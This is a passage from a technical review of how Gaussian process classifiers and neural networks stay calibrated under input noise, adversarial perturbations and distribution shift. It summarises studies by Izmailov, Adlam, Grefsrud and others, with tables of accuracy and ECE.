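| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.50 | 7.9 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 9.0 | 0.51 |

### Confidence can fall faster than accuracy

If all classes use the same kernel and a prior mean of zero, noise shrinks their latent means by nearly the same factor, so the predicted class usually stays the same. The classifier remains calibrated only if its accuracy falls as much as its confidence. If 95% of its predictions are still right at σ = 0.5 but its confidence is 0.68, it is underconfident by 0.27.

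Noise can easily make a GP image classifier underconfident while barely affecting its accuracy. Suppose the typical images of two digits are 10 apart, and the classifier has learned from just these two. It chooses the closer one, so the boundary is 5 away from each. Only noise along the line between them affects accuracy, and with σ = 1 in every direction, it moves an image across the boundary less than once in a million cases. But the kernel depends on the noise in all 784 directions, which would bring the confidence close to 0.5.

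Noise affects a GP classifier differently when there are fewer features. For ten standardised laboratory values and a lengthscale of 3, the kernel factor is 0.87 at σ = 0.5 and 0.59 at σ = 1, but each value may carry information that no other feature repeats. In the earlier clinic example with a single predictor, noise that appeared only at deployment made a GP classifier overconfident. Noise can therefore make a GP classifier either overconfident or underconfident, and results on images are a poor guide to medical tables.

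Noise can also change the predicted class. If the latent functions for two classes have lengthscales of 10 and 14, noise with σ = 0.5 multiplies their scores by 0.38 and 0.61. Scores of 2.0 and 1.5 then become 0.75 and 0.91, so the prediction switches to the second class. A similar change can happen when the kernel includes a constant, which makes predictions return to the overall disease rate instead of 0.5. If the disease is rare, noise can then bring an ill patient's predicted probability of disease below 0.5.

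In a neural network, a unit in the first layer computes w·x + b. Input noise ε adds w·ε, which is zero on average, so the sum keeps its mean but varies more. No factor shrinks the logits as the input moves away from the training data. Suppose a two-class linear classifier, the simplest case, gives every clean input a logit of 4 in favour of the right class. If noise adds an error with standard deviation 4 to the logit, accuracy is 84% but mean confidence is 92%. The classifier is overconfident by 8 percentage points because a logit of −4 gives the wrong class as much confidence as a logit of 4 gives the right one.

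Deep networks have no simple formula for the effect of input noise. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, so noise tends to raise its average output, and later layers can turn that increase into larger or smaller logits. Noise may lower a network's confidence, but the drop need not depend on the input's distance from the training data.

### Inputs that never varied in training

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that averaging over many networks can make accuracy much worse when the inputs shift. Earlier work had shown the effect in a 20-layer Bayesian network. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, it was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a network with a single setting of its weights. Under the strongest pixelation, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

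Izmailov and colleagues studied smaller networks because they wanted samples close to the true posterior. They ran HMC with the whole training set at every step, which took hours on eight processors even for these networks. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units on handwritten digits, and small convolutional networks on the digits and on CIFAR-10. They averaged each prediction over 90 posterior samples and compared the results mainly with those of the maximum a posteriori (MAP) network, which uses the single most probable weights and corresponds to ordinary training with weight decay.

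The accuracies of the fully connected network on digits include those of variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight:

| Test images | MAP | Variational | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 3 | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |

Some pixels near the edge of the image are black, with value zero, in every training example, so the weights on them don't affect the network's training predictions. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for these weights is the same as the prior. MAP training sets them to zero, where the prior density is highest, while each HMC sample has values drawn at random from the prior. This difference has no effect on clean images. When noise makes the edge pixels non-zero, the MAP network still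 multiplies them by zero, but each sampled network multiplies them by random weights and passes the noise to the next layer.

Noise can add a large error to the input of every first-layer unit. The digit networks had a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each weight. If 100 pixels were always black in training, noise with standard deviation 3 on those pixels would produce an error with standard deviation 0.1 × 3 × √100 = 3.

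The same happens with any linear dependence among the inputs. If three laboratory percentages always add up to 100 in the training data, the data cannot determine how the network should respond to a different total. The weights keep their prior spread in that direction, and independent errors in the three readings will change the total, so those weights will affect the output. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the digit images along particular directions. Noise in the 50 directions with the least variation in training barely affected MAP but harmed the HMC average, while noise in the 50 directions with the most variation affected both about equally. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights across the image, so black edge pixels need not be a problem, but these networks have the same weakness if the small patches they process are linearly dependent.

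Small training sets leave more directions undetermined. With 50 training digits, the HMC average had an accuracy of 53.4% on clean test images, compared with 66.4% for MAP. With 1,000 digits, their accuracies were equal. A medical dataset with many features and few patients could have the same problem without any added noise.

The effect on calibration was more mixed than the effect on accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average had a better ECE and log-likelihood than MAP on average, presumably because its sampled networks made different predictions. But it was much worse than a deep ensemble of ten networks under severe corruption, and worse than MAP on both measures for the strongest impulse noise and pixelation.

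Bayesian averaging is guaranteed to be suitably uncertain only if the prior is correct, and these results are consistent with that. A prior that gives edge pixels random weights assumes that those pixels may well affect the label. That assumption is wrong here, so accurate inference reproduces the error. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout avoid it because each ensemble member is roughly a MAP network and dropout also starts from one. Variational inference with independent Gaussians avoids part of the problem because it cannot represent most linear dependencies, but it still gives random weights to pixels that are always black.

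Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs vary little. The prior covariance of the weights is αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and ε is small, and computing it requires no labels. For the convolutional network on digits, this prior raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian network with this prior was the only version that consistently matched deep ensembles on ECE and log-likelihood. The prior helped little on digits altered by brightness changes or fog, which shift all pixels in the same direction. A second prior, which keeps the sum of each filter's weights close to zero, helped with those corruptions.

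### Which kernels share the problem

Izmailov and colleagues note that GP regression and other models linear in their parameters largely avoid the loss of accuracy, because their average prediction equals the MAP prediction. With a linear kernel, for example, noise in a pixel that was black in every training image does not change the dot product with any of those images, so the latent mean stays the same. The latent variance grows, so the classifier becomes less confident without changing its predicted class.

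With an RBF kernel, the noise also leaves the predicted class unchanged, but it shrinks the latent mean toward zero. If 100 of the 784 pixels were always black, noise with σ = 1 in those pixels alone would multiply the latent mean by about 0.61. Giving each feature its own lengthscale does not automatically help. A constant feature contributes a factor of 1 to every kernel value between training cases, whatever its lengthscale, so lengthening it does not improve the marginal likelihood. Such a lengthscale is the GP counterpart of a weight whose posterior equals its prior. Removing constant features before training would avoid the problem, and removing directions with almost no variation should help with linear dependencies.

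The NNGP kernel for ReLU networks is closer to the networks that failed. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, give its formula. With one hidden layer and no bias terms, it is proportional to

‖x‖ ‖x′‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the inputs. Noise perpendicular to the training data makes x longer, which increases its kernel value with every training input.

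Suppose a test image and two training images all have length 1, with the training images at angles of 45° and 60° to the test image. Adding noise of length 3 to the test image's unused pixels raises its NNGP kernel values with the training images from 2.37 to 4.35 and from 1.91 to 3.99. If the training weights are 1 and −1.2, the latent mean changes from 0.08 to −0.43, which changes the predicted class. The prior variance also grows tenfold, so the new prediction would not be confident. Noise in unused pixels can therefore change the predicted class under the NNGP kernel, but not under a linear kernel or an RBF kernel shared by all classes.

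### Noise in the training data as well

Even when training and test measurements are equally noisy, a standard GP classifier may fail to learn the right class frequencies. Villacampa-Calvo and colleagues trained one with a fixed label-error rate of 0.001 and the same latent noise variance at all inputs. Input noise, however, flips labels mostly near class boundaries, where the latent functions change quickly. In a one-dimensional test with known true probabilities, the classifier placed the boundaries correctly but was far too confident near them.

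The first of three alternatives treats the true inputs as latent variables. Each observed input is the true one plus Gaussian noise, and the model estimates a distribution for every true input together with the latent functions. To predict, it draws possible true inputs for the new case and averages the class probabilities over them. The second is the same model, except that a neural network calculates the distribution of each true training input from the noisy input and its label, so the model doesn't store separate parameters for each case.

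The third alternative is a first-order approximation. Near an observed input, it replaces the latent function with a straight line, so an input error ε changes the latent value by ε times the slope. For noise variance V, this adds slope² × V to the latent variance. Noise with variance 0.1 adds 2.5 where the latent function rises by 5 per unit, and nothing where the function is flat. The model is therefore less confident only where an error could change the class. The approximation ignores the curvature of the latent function and any uncertainty about the slope.

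The researchers tested these models on synthetic problems, eight public datasets with 178 to 6,435 cases, and the MNIST digits. They also used 454 gamma-ray sources, each a pulsar, a blazar or a quasar, for which astronomers had published error estimates for three of the six features. In the public datasets and the digits, the researchers added noise themselves and the models had to learn its variance. The table gives NLL and error rate for some of the tests, including Waveform, a public dataset with three classes:

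| Data | Standard GP | Latent inputs | Latent inputs with network | First-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one feature, known noise | 0.88 / 12.5% | 0.29 / 12.9% | 0.35 / 12.5% | 0.50 / 12.8% |
| Synthetic, two features, known variance 0.5 | 1.49 / 21.3% | 0.49 / 20.4% | 0.51 / 20.6% | 0.76 / 20.5% |
| Waveform, added variance 0.5 | 1.01 / 22.5% | 0.98 / 22.5% | 0.50 / 22.2% | 0.57 / 22.5% |
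| MNIST digits, added variance 0.5 | 0.102 / 2.9% | 0.102 / 2.9% | 0.101 / 2.8% | 0.102 / 2.9% |
| Gamma-ray sources | 0.38 / 7.5% | 0.25 / 8.8% | 0.26 / 8.2% | 0.29 / 7.1% |

On the synthetic problems with two features, the standard GP classifier was right 79% of the time, but its NLL of 1.49 was worse than the 1.10 from assigning equal probability to all three classes. Only very confident errors can produce such a score. The GP classifier, usually considered cautious, was overconfident here because the noisy cases lie among the training data, where the latent variance is small.

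Part of the improvement in NLL is possible without modelling the noise. Giving all the standard classifier's predictions a confidence of 0.787, their actual accuracy, and splitting the rest equally between the other two classes would lower its NLL from 1.49 to 0.67. The two latent-input models do better than this, at 0.49 and 0.51, so their confidence must tend to be higher on predictions that are more likely to be correct. The first-order model does worse, at 0.76. On the gamma-ray sources, the same adjustment would give the standard classifier an NLL of 0.32, and all three noise models do better than that. The researchers did not report ECE, so their results do not directly show how well calibrated the models were.

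Knowing the amount of noise matters. When the models had to learn its variance on the synthetic problems, only the latent-input model with the neural network found roughly the right value. The other two usually estimated almost no noise, which may explain why the latent-input model without the network gained so little on Waveform. On the digits, all the models underestimated the noise, and their results were almost identical. The first-order model took 24 seconds per pass through the digits data, compared with 7.2 for the standard classifier and 7.6 for the latent-input model with the network.

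Simpler remedies worked less well. Adding randomly perturbed copies of the training cases did not help the standard classifier. Applying new perturbations to the inputs in each training batch reduced the classifier's NLL from 1.5 to 0.74 at the highest noise level, but raised its error rate from 22% to 26%.

All these tests used the same noise level in training and in use. But the latent-input models have a separate noise variance for each case, so a clinic could enter the known error of its own instrument without collecting new labels. In the clinic example, this would only partly correct the probability, from the standard classifier's 0.94 to about 0.89, compared with a true rate of 0.76. Villacampa-Calvo and colleagues use a very broad prior for the true inputs, so the model would centre the true value on the reading of 2 and average the disease risk around it. To reach 0.76, the model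 would also need to account for most patients having lower values, which a prior fitted to the clinic's own patients could do.

### Worst-case perturbations

Random noise rarely points in the most harmful direction. In the digit example, noise with σ = 0.5 moves an image by about 14 in total but only about 0.5 towards any particular boundary. An adversary who chose the direction could use the full distance of 14 to cross that boundary.

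Cardelli and colleagues define a box of such changes around a test input and bound the probability that a function drawn from the GP posterior falls by more than δ somewhere in the box. Checking points individually is not enough, because ten independent points that are each safe with probability 0.85 are all safe with a probability of only 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20, and a box contains infinitely many points.

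Their bound on the probability of a fall larger than δ is exp(−η² / (2ξ)). Here η is δ minus both the largest fall in the posterior mean within the box and an upper bound on the expected largest random fluctuation. ξ is the largest variance of the difference between the function's value at the test input and its value elsewhere in the box. With ξ = 0.01, the bound is 0.011 if η = 0.3, but 0.61 if η = 0.1, which is of little use. The bound does not apply if η is zero or negative.

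One experiment applied the method to MNIST digits, using the NNGP kernel and 1,000 training images, and allowed changes only within small patches. Raising the largest allowed change per pixel from 0.05 to 0.15 almost doubled the bound for some patches and hardly moved it for others. The highest posterior variance found in the box around each image, relative to the variance at the original image, grew with more training data but fell quickly as the kernel corresponded to deeper networks. High variance is therefore a less reliable warning of an altered image when the kernel corresponds to a deep network.

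This model treated the class labels as regression targets. The bound relies on a Gaussian posterior for the output, so it does not apply to the class probabilities of a true GP classifier. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, bound those probabilities directly. Their algorithm finds limits on the latent mean and variance within the box and converts them into limits on the highest and lowest class probability. It then splits the box into smaller ones and repeats the calculation until the limits are as tight as required. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of features that can change, so they altered only selected parts of the images.

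A narrow range of probabilities does not imply calibration, since a classifier that always returned 0.5 would have the narrowest range possible. The bounds are more useful for comparing versions of the same model. Blaas and colleagues found that expectation propagation gave more robust classifiers than Laplace's approximation on all three of their datasets. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) reports the same result on four datasets, and also reports that robustness increased with longer training of the kernel settings. More accurate inference made these GP classifiers more robust, whereas the most accurate inference gave the least robust predictions under noise in the networks of Izmailov and colleagues.

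## Direct comparisons of the two kinds of classifier

The effect of noise depends on the kernel, the number of features and how much the noise reduces accuracy, so theory alone cannot rank the two kinds of classifier. Experiments that test both on the same data are rare. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) still reports that few benchmarks compare the calibration of different methods.

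### A Gaussian process derived from a network

The closest thing to a controlled experiment compares a neural network with a Gaussian process that has the same architecture and prior. Before training, a network's weights are random, so its output for a given input is a sum of random contributions from the units in the last hidden layer. As the layers grow wider, the sum has more terms, and by the central limit theorem the outputs for any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. In the limit they form a Gaussian process, called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). Its kernel can be calculated layer by layer from the architecture, the activation function and the variances of the random weights and biases. Ordinary training starts from one random function and adjusts it, while an NNGP classifier averages over all the functions that remain plausible given the data.

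Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, compared the two kinds of classifier on CIFAR-10, using 45,000 photographs for training and 5,000 for choosing settings. Their NNGP classifier had a softmax likelihood, and they sampled from its posterior instead of fitting a Gaussian to it. With ten classes, this meant sampling 450,000 latent values for the training images alone, so they used only kernels that are quick to compute. The convolutional versions had one or two hidden layers and no pooling, a step that averages features over neighbouring positions. This probably explains the low accuracy on clean images, 0.58 for the network and 0.61 for the NNGP. A larger network in the same paper reached about 0.94.

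In the main comparison, the researchers chose the depth, activation function and weight variances that suited the NNGP and reused them for the network. They tuned only the network's width, learning rate and length of training. On clean images, ECE was 0.283 for the network and 0.031 for the NNGP. Under the strongest of five grades of artificial fog, ECE rose to 0.420 for the network and 0.134 for the NNGP, and both models were about 29% accurate. Fully connected versions gave a similar result, with an ECE of 0.279 for the network and 0.057 for the NNGP under the strongest fog.

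Sharing settings could have put the network at a disadvantage, so Adlam and colleagues also tuned all of its settings independently. This made the convolutional network more accurate than the NNGP, but no better calibrated under fog:

| Grade of fog | Fully tuned network: accuracy / ECE | NNGP: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.632 / 0.265 | 0.609 / 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.617 / 0.258 | 0.590 / 0.042 |
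| 2 | 0.552 / 0.287 | 0.519 / 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.480 / 0.333 | 0.445 / 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.409 / 0.381 | 0.380 / 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.301 / 0.472 | 0.289 / 0.134 |

### How much of the advantage is a response to fog

Much of the NNGP's advantage was already present on clean images. Its ECE was 0.234 lower than the fully tuned network's without fog and 0.338 lower under the strongest fog. Compared with the network that shared its settings, its ECE was 0.252 lower without fog and 0.286 lower under the strongest fog, so the fog added very little to that advantage.

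Temperature scaling would probably have removed much of the difference on clean images, but Adlam and colleagues do not report applying it to these networks. The NNGP had a setting with a similar effect, a constant that multiplies its kernel and works like an output scale. The researchers tuned this constant along with the other settings to get the best log-likelihood on held-out images. In the network, the constant sets only the spread of the last layer's initial weights, which training then changes. The researchers also excluded convolutional training runs shorter than 131,072 steps from their search, although networks are often best calibrated early in training.

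The NLL on clean images suggests how much the network needed such a correction. The network with shared settings chose the right class for 57.6% of the images, but its NLL was 2.18 per image, barely better than the 2.30 from giving all ten classes equal probability. A crude adjustment that set the confidence of every prediction to 57.6% and split the rest equally among the other nine classes would lower the NLL to 1.61, closing about half of the gap to the NNGP's 1.12. A fitted temperature would probably close more of the gap, because it would keep the network's distinctions between easier and harder images.

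Adlam and colleagues also measured confidence on images from other datasets and found some evidence that the NNGP responds better to unfamiliar inputs. Mean confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so on clean CIFAR-10 images it was between 0.58 and 0.64 for the NNGP and at most 0.86 for the network with shared settings. On house numbers, it was 0.46 for the NNGP and 0.72 for the network, so the two falls may have been about equal. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other kinds of object, it was 0.47 for the NNGP, a fall of at least 0.10, and 0.81 for the network, a fall of at most 0.05. A softened network might have shown a larger fall than the original, because softmax probabilities close to 1 barely change when the logits do.

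The NNGP and the network had the same prior, so Adlam and colleagues attribute the network's poor calibration partly to training that ends in a single setting of the weights. That seems right, but they did not test an ensemble of the same small networks. The experiment therefore supports averaging over many settings of the weights, but it does not show that the average has to come from a Gaussian process.

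### The regression version and the RBF kernel

To avoid sampling from a non-Gaussian posterior, Adlam and colleagues also treated the labels as regression targets. They took the probability of a class to be the posterior probability that its value is the largest. They tested three kernels on the full set of distorted CIFAR-10 images from the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues:

| Kernel | Accuracy: upper quartile / median / lower quartile | ECE: median / upper quartile |
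|---|---|---|
| RBF | 0.573 / 0.566 / 0.549 | 0.052 / 0.069 |
| Fully connected NNGP | 0.574 / 0.561 / 0.541 | 0.039 / 0.065 |
| Convolutional NNGP | 0.683 / 0.659 / 0.628 | 0.046 / 0.071 |

The plain RBF kernel did almost as well on ECE as the kernels derived from networks, so the low ECE does not depend on the NNGP. The deep ensemble in the 2019 comparison had a median ECE of 0.037 and an upper quartile of 0.110, so the convolutional NNGP was about as well calibrated as the ensemble under typical distortion and better calibrated under severe distortion.

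However, most distortions hardly affected the accuracy of these models, probably in part because blur and noise remove fine detail, which such weak classifiers hardly use. For half of the distorted test sets, the RBF model's accuracy was between 0.549 and 0.573. A constant confidence of 0.566 would have given an ECE of at most 0.017 on those sets, lower than the model's actual median. A low ECE here is therefore weak evidence that confidence responded to the distortion.

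### Pretrained features

Adlam and colleagues reached higher accuracy by placing an NNGP on features from EfficientNet-B3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They again used the regression version and compared it with neural final layers on the same features, over all the distorted CIFAR-10 images:

| Model | Median accuracy | ECE: median / upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Neural final layers | 0.802 | 0.160 / 0.247 |
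| With temperature scaling | 0.802 | 0.030 / 0.092 |
| Ensemble of final layers with dropout and temperature scaling | 0.813 | 0.028 / 0.079 |
| NNGP | 0.813 | 0.025 / 0.044 |
| Whole network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | 0.894 | 0.015 / 0.051 |
| NNGP on the fine-tuned features | 0.896 | 0.022 / 0.046 |

Temperature scaling removed 96% of the difference in median ECE between the ordinary final layers and the NNGP, and 76% at the upper quartile. The remaining upper-quartile difference, 0.092 for the temperature-scaled layers against 0.044 for the NNGP, is the best evidence in the paper that the NNGP handles severe shift better than a network with one fitted temperature. But fine-tuning the whole network, with no Gaussian process, gave almost the same calibration as the NNGP on the original features and much higher accuracy. An RBF kernel on those features was nearly as good as the NNGP kernel.

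The researchers also tested a wide network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. An NNGP on its features had a median ECE of 0.017 and an upper quartile of 0.039, compared with 0.066 and 0.077 for an ensemble of five complete networks. The ensemble had the higher median accuracy, 0.866 against 0.834.

This ensemble may have been a weak baseline for calibration. Its members had trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and discourages confident predictions. Temperature scaling raised a single network's upper-quartile ECE from 0.079 to 0.126. This would happen if the network was underconfident on clean images and the fitted temperature made it more confident. Averaging the predictions of several underconfident networks lowers confidence further.

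### Data with known probabilities

Grefsrud and colleagues generated their own data so that they could compare each prediction with the true probability, which is unknown for individual cases in real data. Each case was a point in a plane. Its direction from the centre was random, and its distance came from a gamma distribution that differed between the two classes. A formula then gives the true class probability at every point. The classes overlap so much that even a classifier using this formula would be right only about 74% of the time.

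They made two such datasets and trained six methods on between 250 and 10,000 points. One was a GP classifier with an RBF kernel. Four used ReLU networks:

- an ensemble of 20 networks
- an ensemble in which half of the members have a bias towards each class
- Monte Carlo dropout
- evidential deep learning, in which one network outputs a distribution over class probabilities

The sixth method was a Dirichlet process mixture, a Bayesian model of how features and classes occur together.

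Where training data were plentiful, all six methods were reasonably well calibrated, and they improved with more data. The GP classifier scored better than many of the others on the first dataset and worse on the second.

In the sparse outer part of the test data, the GP's probabilities were too close to 0.5 in both datasets, which worsened its calibration there but barely affected scores for the whole test set. The networks' results in this region depended on whether their extrapolation happened to match the true probabilities. In the second dataset it did, and the networks were almost exactly right. In the first, they underestimated the probability of one class at moderate distances and overestimated it further out.

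Grefsrud and colleagues then tested points much further away, at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 from the centre, while most of the training data lay within 20 or 30. The GP returned a probability of about 0.5 with high uncertainty, measured as the spread of the class probability over the posterior. Most of the networks returned a probability close to 1 with almost no uncertainty. Even the ensembles did this, because networks trained from different random starts almost always extrapolated to the same class. Changing the networks' size or training settings reduced this confidence mainly in networks that also fitted the familiar data badly. Replacing the ReLUs with tanh units, whose output is bounded, lowered the average probability to about 0.8, but the estimates varied widely with direction.

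The formula makes one class almost certain at such distances, so the networks may have been right. But they were confident because ReLU networks extrapolate linearly, not because they had data there. The GP's prediction of 0.5 was a better warning that the input was unfamiliar, even where it was a worse estimate of the probability.

The GP's uncertainty about distant points depended on the fitted output scale. In the first dataset the scale fell from 1.97 with 250 training points to 1.09 with 10,000, and in the second it fell from 1.87 to 1.63. The GP therefore became less uncertain about distant points as training data were added, even though all the new data lay near the centre.

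An extra test examined the extreme case in which both classes had the same distribution, so the true probability was 0.5 everywhere. The GP's fitted output variance quickly approached zero as the number of training points grew. The GP correctly predicted about 0.5, but with almost no uncertainty at any distance from the data. It was well calibrated on this problem, but its uncertainty could no longer be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Of the six methods, only the Dirichlet process mixture remained highly uncertain far from the data. In the main experiment, however, its predicted probabilities far from the data had moved away from 0.5 as the training set grew, which the researchers suspect was a numerical error.

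### Seizure detection with distorted features

van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, tested noise on tabular features directly. Their classification data consist of 11,500 one-second recordings of electrical activity in the brain, each with 178 readings, and the task is to recognise seizures. They compared an ensemble of ten networks with two deep Gaussian processes, in which the outputs of one layer of GPs become the inputs of the next.

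The standard deep GP uses inducing points and a variational posterior, like SVGP, and passes random samples between its layers. The other version, a deep sigma point process, replaces these samples with a few learned points. Its training directly maximises the probability that the averaged predictions give to the labels, with a penalty for moving far from the prior. Any improvement in its calibration may therefore come from this training objective rather than a more accurate posterior.

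On the undistorted test data, the models performed as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.976 | 0.040 | 0.073 |
| Deep sigma point process | 0.969 | 0.035 | 0.091 |
| Deep GP | 0.912 | 0.054 | 0.258 |

The ECEs of the ensemble and the sigma point process differ by 0.005, which is too little to separate them. With 2,300 test cases and an accuracy near 0.97, chance alone gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.004. The ensemble had the better NLL.

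The researchers then distorted the test features in five ways, each at increasing severity. They added Gaussian noise, set values to zero, multiplied all values by a constant, swapped values between cases, and inserted outliers three standard deviations away. They retrained each model five times and combined the results for all five distortions in one box plot per severity level.

ECE stayed low for all three models. The sigma point process had the lowest median ECE at most severities, but its results varied more as the distortion increased. The ensemble had the highest accuracy throughout. These results give some support both to the paper's abstract, which emphasises the ensemble's robustness, and to its conclusion, which emphasises the calibration of the sigma point process. The plots combine the five distortions, so they do not show which model handled random noise best.

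These results are also weak evidence about an ordinary GP classifier with an RBF kernel on the raw readings. The first layer of the chosen deep models reduced 178 readings to five values, so two very different recordings can look similar to the next layer. A deep GP can therefore lose the sensitivity to distance that makes a single RBF layer less confident far from its training data.

### Buckling columns

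Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022), in *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, included an ordinary GP classifier with an RBF kernel as a baseline. Each input gives the stiffness of a column at 16 positions, and the classifier predicts whether the column will buckle under a fixed compression. Stiffness takes one of two values in the first dataset, one of three in the second, and any value within a continuous range in the third. The researchers trained the GP and ten networks on 10,000 simulated columns from each dataset, and also averaged the ten networks' probabilities.

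The individual networks varied widely in ECE and tended to be worse calibrated than the GP. The ensemble had a lower error rate and ECE than the individual networks, and performed about as well as the GP on both. Temperature scaling gave only small and inconsistent improvements. Larger training sets (from 200 to 10,000 columns) generally improved the accuracy and calibration of both the GP and the ensemble.

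The researchers added no noise and tested no shift. The labels come from a deterministic physical simulation, so each column's true probability of buckling is 0 or 1 and all of the uncertainty is epistemic. These data favour averaging, unlike medical data, which also contain aleatoric uncertainty.

### A newer kind of network for tables

Since these studies, TabPFN, a new kind of neural network, has become a serious competitor on small tabular datasets. It is a transformer pretrained on many synthetic datasets. It takes a labelled training set and new cases as input and returns class probabilities without further training. The synthetic datasets are drawn from a prior over prediction problems, so TabPFN's output approximates a Bayesian average under that prior. Bayesian averaging therefore distinguishes GPs from neural networks less clearly than it used to.

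*On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of TabPFN with GP classifiers that use the Dirichlet method of Milios and colleagues. The four tasks were to predict whether an electrical grid is stable, whether a truss design is valid, whether an object in the sky is a star, a galaxy or a quasar, and which of seven faults a steel plate has. The training sets had at most 300 cases.

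On average, TabPFN was slightly better than the GPs. On the grid data, which have two classes and only continuous features, the GPs had overtaken both versions of TabPFN in accuracy by the time there were 200 training cases. The GPs with the two smoother kernels were also at least as well calibrated as TabPFN on these data. TabPFN 2.5 kept its advantage on the other three tasks, which have more classes or include categorical features.

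The GPs' calibration also depended on the kernel. The researchers compared an RBF kernel and a similar one with adjustable smoothness to a Matérn kernel that assumes a much rougher function. The Matérn kernel had the worst marginal likelihood on all four tasks. It also gave the worst calibration of the GPs on the grid data with at least 200 cases, but the best on the steel plates. Choosing the kernel by marginal likelihood would therefore have missed the best-calibrated GP for the steel plates.

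Johnson and colleagues did not test distribution shift. *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, from a regression problem in astronomy. The task is to predict a probability distribution for a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance. On familiar data, the GP was better calibrated than TabPFN-3.5 across the range of brightness. The largest deviation in any tenth of that range was 0.021 for the GP and 0.047 for TabPFN. On samples of more distant galaxies, the GP fell further behind TabPFN as the shift grew. Some of these galaxies had redshifts above the range the GP had learned, so it gave them zero probability and its NLL was infinite. This affected at most 35 galaxies in any sample of more than 60,000.

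A classifier with a fixed list of classes would not have this particular problem, but it could still lose ground under shift.

### Differences in baseline, kernel and data

Across the experiments, a GP classifier is usually better calibrated than a single uncorrected network, but much of this advantage disappears against a stronger baseline. On buckling columns, an ensemble of ten networks matched the GP, and on pretrained image features, fitting a single temperature removed nearly all of the difference in median ECE. The choice of baseline can explain why Adlam and colleagues found a very large advantage on raw images while van der Lende and colleagues found almost none on brain recordings.

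The GPs also differed in how accurately they represented the posterior. Adlam and colleagues sampled from it. The buckling study and Grefsrud and colleagues used scikit-learn's GP classifier, which uses Laplace's approximation and may be underconfident as a result. The deep GPs used inducing points.

A regression study suggests that approximating a Gaussian process (GP) can increase its error more than replacing it with a neural network. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compared an exact GP, an approximate GP and several neural methods on data from a turbulence model. The exact GP had the smallest errors and the best uncertainty estimates, and a deep ensemble came second on both. The approximate GP's typical error was nearly 80 times that of the exact GP and larger than that of any neural method.

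The best-supported property specific to Gaussian processes is caution far from the data, given a suitable kernel. In the experiment of Grefsrud and colleagues, a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel showed this caution, but an ensemble of 20 networks did not. Such caution improves calibration only if the true probabilities far from the data are moderate, which they were not in that experiment. It also gives little protection against a noisy laboratory value that still lies within the normal range.

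None of these studies isolates the effect of random input noise on an ordinary GP classifier for tabular data. Van der Lende and colleagues come closest, but they used deep GPs and combined noise with four other distortions. None of the studies compared the GP with a network softened to have the same signed gap on clean data. Zheng and colleagues report large improvements for an unfamiliar hospital, but their GP receives features from a pretrained neural network, so the improvements depend on both.

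## Gaussian processes on top of neural features

GP classifiers for images usually work on features from a neural network's encoder instead of raw pixels. The encoder then determines which images count as similar, and the GP can respond only to differences that the features preserve.

### Why pixel distances are a poor guide

An RBF kernel compares two images by the distance between their pixel values, which often has little to do with what the images show. In a black image with a white vertical line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moving the line one pixel to the side changes 40 pixels, so the new image is √40 ≈ 6.3 away from the original. Erasing the line changes only 20, so the blank image is √20 ≈ 4.5 away. With a lengthscale of 5, the kernel gives the original a correlation of 0.45 with the shifted line and 0.67 with the blank image, although most people would find the two lines nearly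 identical.

Changing the lengthscale does not help, because the blank image stays closer. A classifier could learn from examples of lines in every position, but real objects also vary in size, angle and lighting, so the number of examples needed grows very quickly. This is probably why the RBF kernel of Adlam and colleagues classified only about 57% of distorted CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with about 81% for their NNGP on pretrained features.

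### Learning the kernel and the encoder together

A GP head takes the place of the network's final layer. If h(x) is the encoder's feature vector for input x, the RBF kernel becomes

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² / (2ℓ²)).

One can keep a pretrained encoder fixed, or train its weights together with the kernel's settings, usually by maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. Researchers call this joint training deep kernel learning.

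The GP posterior expresses uncertainty about the function from features to latent values, but it treats the features as known. A new image whose features resemble those of the wrong class can therefore get a confident wrong prediction, as with other last-layer methods.

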